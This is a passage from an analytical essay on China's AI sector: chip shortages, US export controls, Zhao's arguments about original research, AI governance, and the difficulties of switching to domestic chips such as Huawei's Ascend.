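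Chinese companies have also become good at coping with the shortage. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) say the industry is managing it, although this takes engineering time, and they don't consider it a crisis. The food delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If the claim is true, Chinese chips can train very large models, though a model's size doesn't show how good it is.

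Yao, who used to work at OpenAI, comes closest to Zhao's argument about innovation. He named software and chip production, especially the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, as China's main bottlenecks, but he thought people's attitudes mattered more. He said many talented Chinese researchers rush to improve on something once somebody has shown it can be done, while few want to work on problems such as long-term memory, where nobody knows whether a solution exists. He blamed the economy, the business environment and the culture for this. More chips would make risky experiments cheaper, but on his account many researchers would still prefer safer problems.

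## Self-reliance, openness and decoupling

At the end of her May 2024 speech, Zhao granted that some people blame Americans for holding China back, but she thought it essential that China not hold itself back. She was referring mainly to "low-level imitative competition", which was her complaint about the hundred-model battle.

Zhao first recommends building up basic research, starting with education. She says China should set up AI courses, review how its universities teach, and encourage academic openness and collaboration. Without this groundwork, she says, everything else would be "water without a source". She also recommends patience, because each industry that AI changes will go through its own cycle, starting with the underlying technology and reaching applications late. Finally, she says China should meet global competition with a more open mind.

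Zhao's remarks are rather general. She doesn't say how much money basic research should get, how start-ups could be patient when each new generation of models puts many of them out of business, or whether openness includes relying on foreign chips. She doesn't mention decoupling in this speech or in the published accounts of her later remarks, so her view of it is unknown, though she may have discussed it elsewhere.

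### Two meanings of self-reliance

Beijing uses "self-reliance" to mean replacing foreign parts, but the term can also mean being able to invent new technology. A country can have one without the other. A Chinese factory that made perfect copies of Nvidia's chips would remove a chokepoint without inventing anything, while a Chinese lab that invented a new kind of model on rented Nvidia chips would still depend on foreign hardware.

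Zhao clearly favours the second kind. Her recommendations are about research and education, and none mentions domestic chips, though she doesn't oppose making them.

Her warning about electric vehicles shows the same preference. She says Chinese carmakers were innovative a decade earlier, for example in batteries and "intelligent experiences", but the industry is now stuck in low-level repetition. She counts as part of this repetition the arrival of Xiaomi, a phone maker that had launched its first car less than two months before the speech. She hopes AI research won't go the same way.

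This is an odd warning, since China makes most of the world's electric cars. Many officials would welcome the same success in AI. Competition between similar cars also pushed prices down, which helped sales, and companies with large sales can pay for more research. Zhao gives no evidence that the crowding has reduced innovation. Her comparison makes sense only if originality matters more than market share. China could supply cheap, good AI models to much of the world while still waiting for American labs to invent the next kind.

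### Governance

Zhao ends her advice with the most puzzling sentence in the speech, in which she says that China should be more proactive in AI innovation even if this means "taking a break in AI governance, norms, and ethical frameworks". If she meant this literally, she was asking China to suspend work on rules for AI. That would have been bold, because the Cyberspace Administration, which polices her website, also regulates Chinese chatbots.

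The sentence may be mistranslated. The Chinese word for a breakthrough is 突破, and 甚至 can mean "and even". Zhao could have said that China should be more active in innovation and even make breakthroughs in governance, norms and ethics, which is nearly the opposite. This is a guess, because TMTPost's Chinese site also carries her speech in English and a Chinese text doesn't seem to be online. Until one is found, the sentence is poor evidence that she wants weaker rules.

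In September 2025 she told the summit at Stanford that innovation and social responsibility must go hand in hand. She asked whether innovation would chase short-term gains or create long-term fairness and value, zhangxinyue reported. If she meant the 2024 sentence literally, she had since changed her mind, or at least her emphasis. But she was launching a product at an event where a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission also spoke, and few people in that position would argue against responsibility. She didn't propose any rules, so it is hard to tell what she would want governments to do.

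On 7 December 2026, according to TMTPost, Zhao described two paths in the AI race. One is to keep making breakthroughs at the frontier, which depends on holding the technical lead and attracting the best people. The other is to turn AI into products and get more people to use them. She said America is stronger on the first path and China on the second. In her view, a country's path determines how it approaches governance, and countries should talk to each other to find common ground between the two.

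TMTPost doesn't explain why a country's path in AI should determine how it governs the technology. Perhaps a country that builds the most capable models worries first about what those models could do, while a country that puts AI into cars and clinics worries first about faulty products. If so, their worries should converge fairly quickly. Chinese models have trailed American ones by only months, so China will soon have to deal with whatever dangers the American models bring.

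It is also unclear how much of this is Zhao's own view. TMTPost describes her talk as a summary of guests' opinions together with her observations of Silicon Valley. TMTPost's preview, *我们把2026 T-EDGE创新大会所有的议程蒸馏成这26个问题*, mentions only the observations. The summary attributes her point about bubbles to investors, and the bet on "physical AI" (AI that acts in the real world, as in robots) to Google X founder Sebastian Thrun and others. It attributes the two paths to nobody, and says only that governance "is thought" (被认为) to differ between them.

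The idea may have come from a session on governance the evening before. TMTPost's timetable, *从硅谷到北京，双城智能大迁移，2026 T-EDGE完整时间表来啦*, lists Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, as a participant. It describes the session as a clash between strict legislation, flexible markets and a pragmatic approach that puts industry first. Zhao has only two paths, and strict legislation has no obvious place in either, so if this session was her source, she or someone else simplified it. The safest conclusion is that she thought the idea worth passing on.

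Sinification notes that many observers likewise contrast China's quick adoption of practical AI with America's pursuit of artificial general intelligence. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) draws a slightly different contrast, with America ahead in software and AI agents and China ahead in physical AI.

Ding disagrees because he thinks China is behind in spreading AI as well as in inventing it. His essay is at least two years old, and Chinese use of AI has grown since. By June 2025 it had reached 30 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) a day, 300 times the level a year and a half earlier, according to TMTPost's *From Nvidia to DeepSeek*. But this growth doesn't show that China is ahead of America. In 2024 Zhao herself doubted that China could make full use of its huge market in the short term.

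China can't avoid the chip problem by taking the second path and concentrating on adoption, because that also needs a lot of chips. Thrun expects physical AI to need more computing power than language models do. Rhodium Group argued in 2025 that a shortage of chips for inference was holding back the spread of AI through China's economy, arguably a more pressing problem than the shortage for training.

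At a meeting in Beijing in May 2026, the American and Chinese heads of state agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The US government nevertheless restricted Chinese access to rented chips six months later.

### What TMTPost publishes about domestic chips

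TMTPost's two long English articles of 2025 on AI chips carry the byline zhangxinyue, as does the report from Stanford. Zhao didn't write them, so they show what her outlet publishes and not necessarily what she thinks. The July article, *China Eyes Breakthroughs in AI Chip Power as Global Arms Race Accelerates*, treats US restrictions as a problem that new chip designs could help China get around. The October article, *From Nvidia to DeepSeek*, goes further and says the restrictions have "inadvertently accelerated" Chinese innovation.

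Both articles favour the reconfigurable chip. A GPU works through a stream of instructions and keeps moving intermediate results to and from memory. A reconfigurable chip changes the connections between its arithmetic units to suit the calculation, so more results can pass directly from one unit to the next. In principle, this would let China get more out of factories that can't make the smallest circuits, and would reduce the demand for fast memory.

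This is much closer to Zhao's idea of self-reliance than copying Nvidia would be. In the October article, Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University, warns that China will remain a follower if it sticks to existing chip designs. Zhao says much the same about models.

But the articles rely heavily on people who sell these chips. The July article's main source is Yin Shouyi, a Tsinghua professor and co-founder of Qingwei Intelligence, which makes reconfigurable chips. In October TMTPost quoted him again, identifying him only as a Tsinghua dean. It also quoted Qingwei's chief executive, Wang Bo, but used the company's English name, Tsing Micro. Wang said that to win customers from their rivals, Chinese chips would need to offer at least five times the performance for the same price. The article doesn't show that Qingwei's chips do this.

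The October article does discuss the difficulties at length. The head of Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU maker, told TMTPost's readers that production capacity was three million GPUs short. But the article calls the GAIN AI Act, which would make Nvidia serve American customers first, "newly enacted", when it was still a bill.

### Whether US controls sped up substitution

Others share TMTPost's view that the controls helped Chinese chipmakers. Rhodium Group says the 2022 rules "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin warns that America's strategy, which includes denying China as many chips as possible, could be far worse than the threat it is meant to address.

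A change in the scope of the controls may explain part of the effect. In an August 2026 interview with Fudan University, Cai Cuihong says that the first Trump administration mostly targeted particular companies and transactions, while Biden's targeted China's ability to develop frontier AI. Under the earlier approach, a Chinese company that Washington hadn't singled out could keep buying American chips without much worry. After 2022, every Chinese company with large AI plans had a reason to look for alternatives to them.

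The evidence for higher demand for domestic chips is fairly strong. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to 50% in four years, according to a figure that Jensen Huang has used to argue for looser controls. The market research firm IDC put the share of domestic chips at about 35% in the first half of 2025. The October article also cites a $4 billion fall in Nvidia's sales as a sign that Chinese buyers were moving to domestic chips, but Washington blocked the H20 for almost all of that quarter, so the fall shows little about what the buyers wanted.

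It is much less certain whether the controls also sped up production. Rhodium Group reports an internal US government estimate that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and other estimates of 700,000 or more. TMTPost's industry sources expected nearly a million. Rhodium's higher figure includes chips whose main component was made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, so some of what looked like substitution was Taiwanese manufacturing. Huawei had obtained those components through two little-known Chinese design firms.

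Washington's restrictions on finished chips give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, while its restrictions on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory make it harder for Huawei to supply them. The controls probably sped up investment in domestic chips but slowed their manufacture. China would have invested to some extent anyway, because it was worried about chokepoints before these controls.

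### What switching costs

Most AI developers write programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software for its chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is newer, and Rhodium Group considers CUDA far easier to use and maintain. A company that switches to CANN has to adapt and test code that already works, while its competitors spend that time improving their models. DeepSeek's delayed training run suggests how much time switching can take.

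Huawei has reportedly been working on software that translates CUDA programs to run on Ascend chips. Huawei took a similar approach with its phones, which could run Android apps until it was ready to launch a fully independent system in 2024. A good translator would let developers switch gradually, though Rhodium Group expects one to be hard to build.

Developers can also design models with Chinese chips in mind. When DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, it said it had used a number format, UE8M0 FP8, for the next generation of domestic chips. FP8 stores a number in eight bits, which saves memory but covers a small range, so groups of numbers share a scaling factor. In UE8M0 this factor is always a power of two, so multiplying by it takes very little computation. Such work should make later models easier to move to Chinese chips.

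Another difficulty is that China has several chipmakers, each with its own software. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has built a shared system, FlagOS, with Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads and others. If it works well, developers won't have to adapt their programs separately for every chip.

### How far China can choose openness

China can follow much of Zhao's advice by itself, such as reforming its universities, publishing research and welcoming foreign competitors. But it needs American permission to buy American chips, and this is the best argument for substituting domestic ones. Nvidia's chips may be the better choice for each individual company, but if every company chooses them, Washington can cut them all off at once, as it did by restricting the H20 in April 2025.

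Domestic chips could also make American ones easier to get. Rhodium Group points out that if Washington loosens its limits as Chinese chips improve, supporting Huawei puts pressure on Washington to loosen them further. A Chinese lab that wants to keep using Nvidia chips therefore benefits from Huawei's progress. In emphasizing original research, Zhao gives little weight to this benefit, which even a mediocre copy of an American chip could provide.

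Beijing restricts purchases as well. In 2024 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, introduced energy-efficiency rules that technically barred data centres from installing the H20. The Cyberspace Administration can keep foreign products out of critical systems on cybersecurity and data-security grounds. Under the "autonomous and controllable" criteria, officials can also restrict foreign technology once domestic suppliers can replace it. In July 2025 Rhodium Group thought Beijing was trying to avoid intervening so heavily that it slowed its own AI companies. But buyers can see from even an unenforced rule where policy is heading, and Beijing could use the same powers against the H200.

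Blocking chips that Washington was willing to sell would fit Zhao's description of China holding itself back. Chinese labs would lose computing power they could legally buy, at a time when Huawei couldn't make enough to replace it. The best defence of this policy is that Chinese chipmakers need customers. Their software improves when many developers use it and report its faults, and few will do so if they can easily get Nvidia chips.

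This argument justifies requiring companies to buy some domestic chips, but not banning American ones altogether. For instance, labs could keep Nvidia's chips for training, where a delay holds up the next model, and move more of their inference to Huawei's. Domestic chipmakers would get customers, and the labs would have some protection if Washington changed its policy again.
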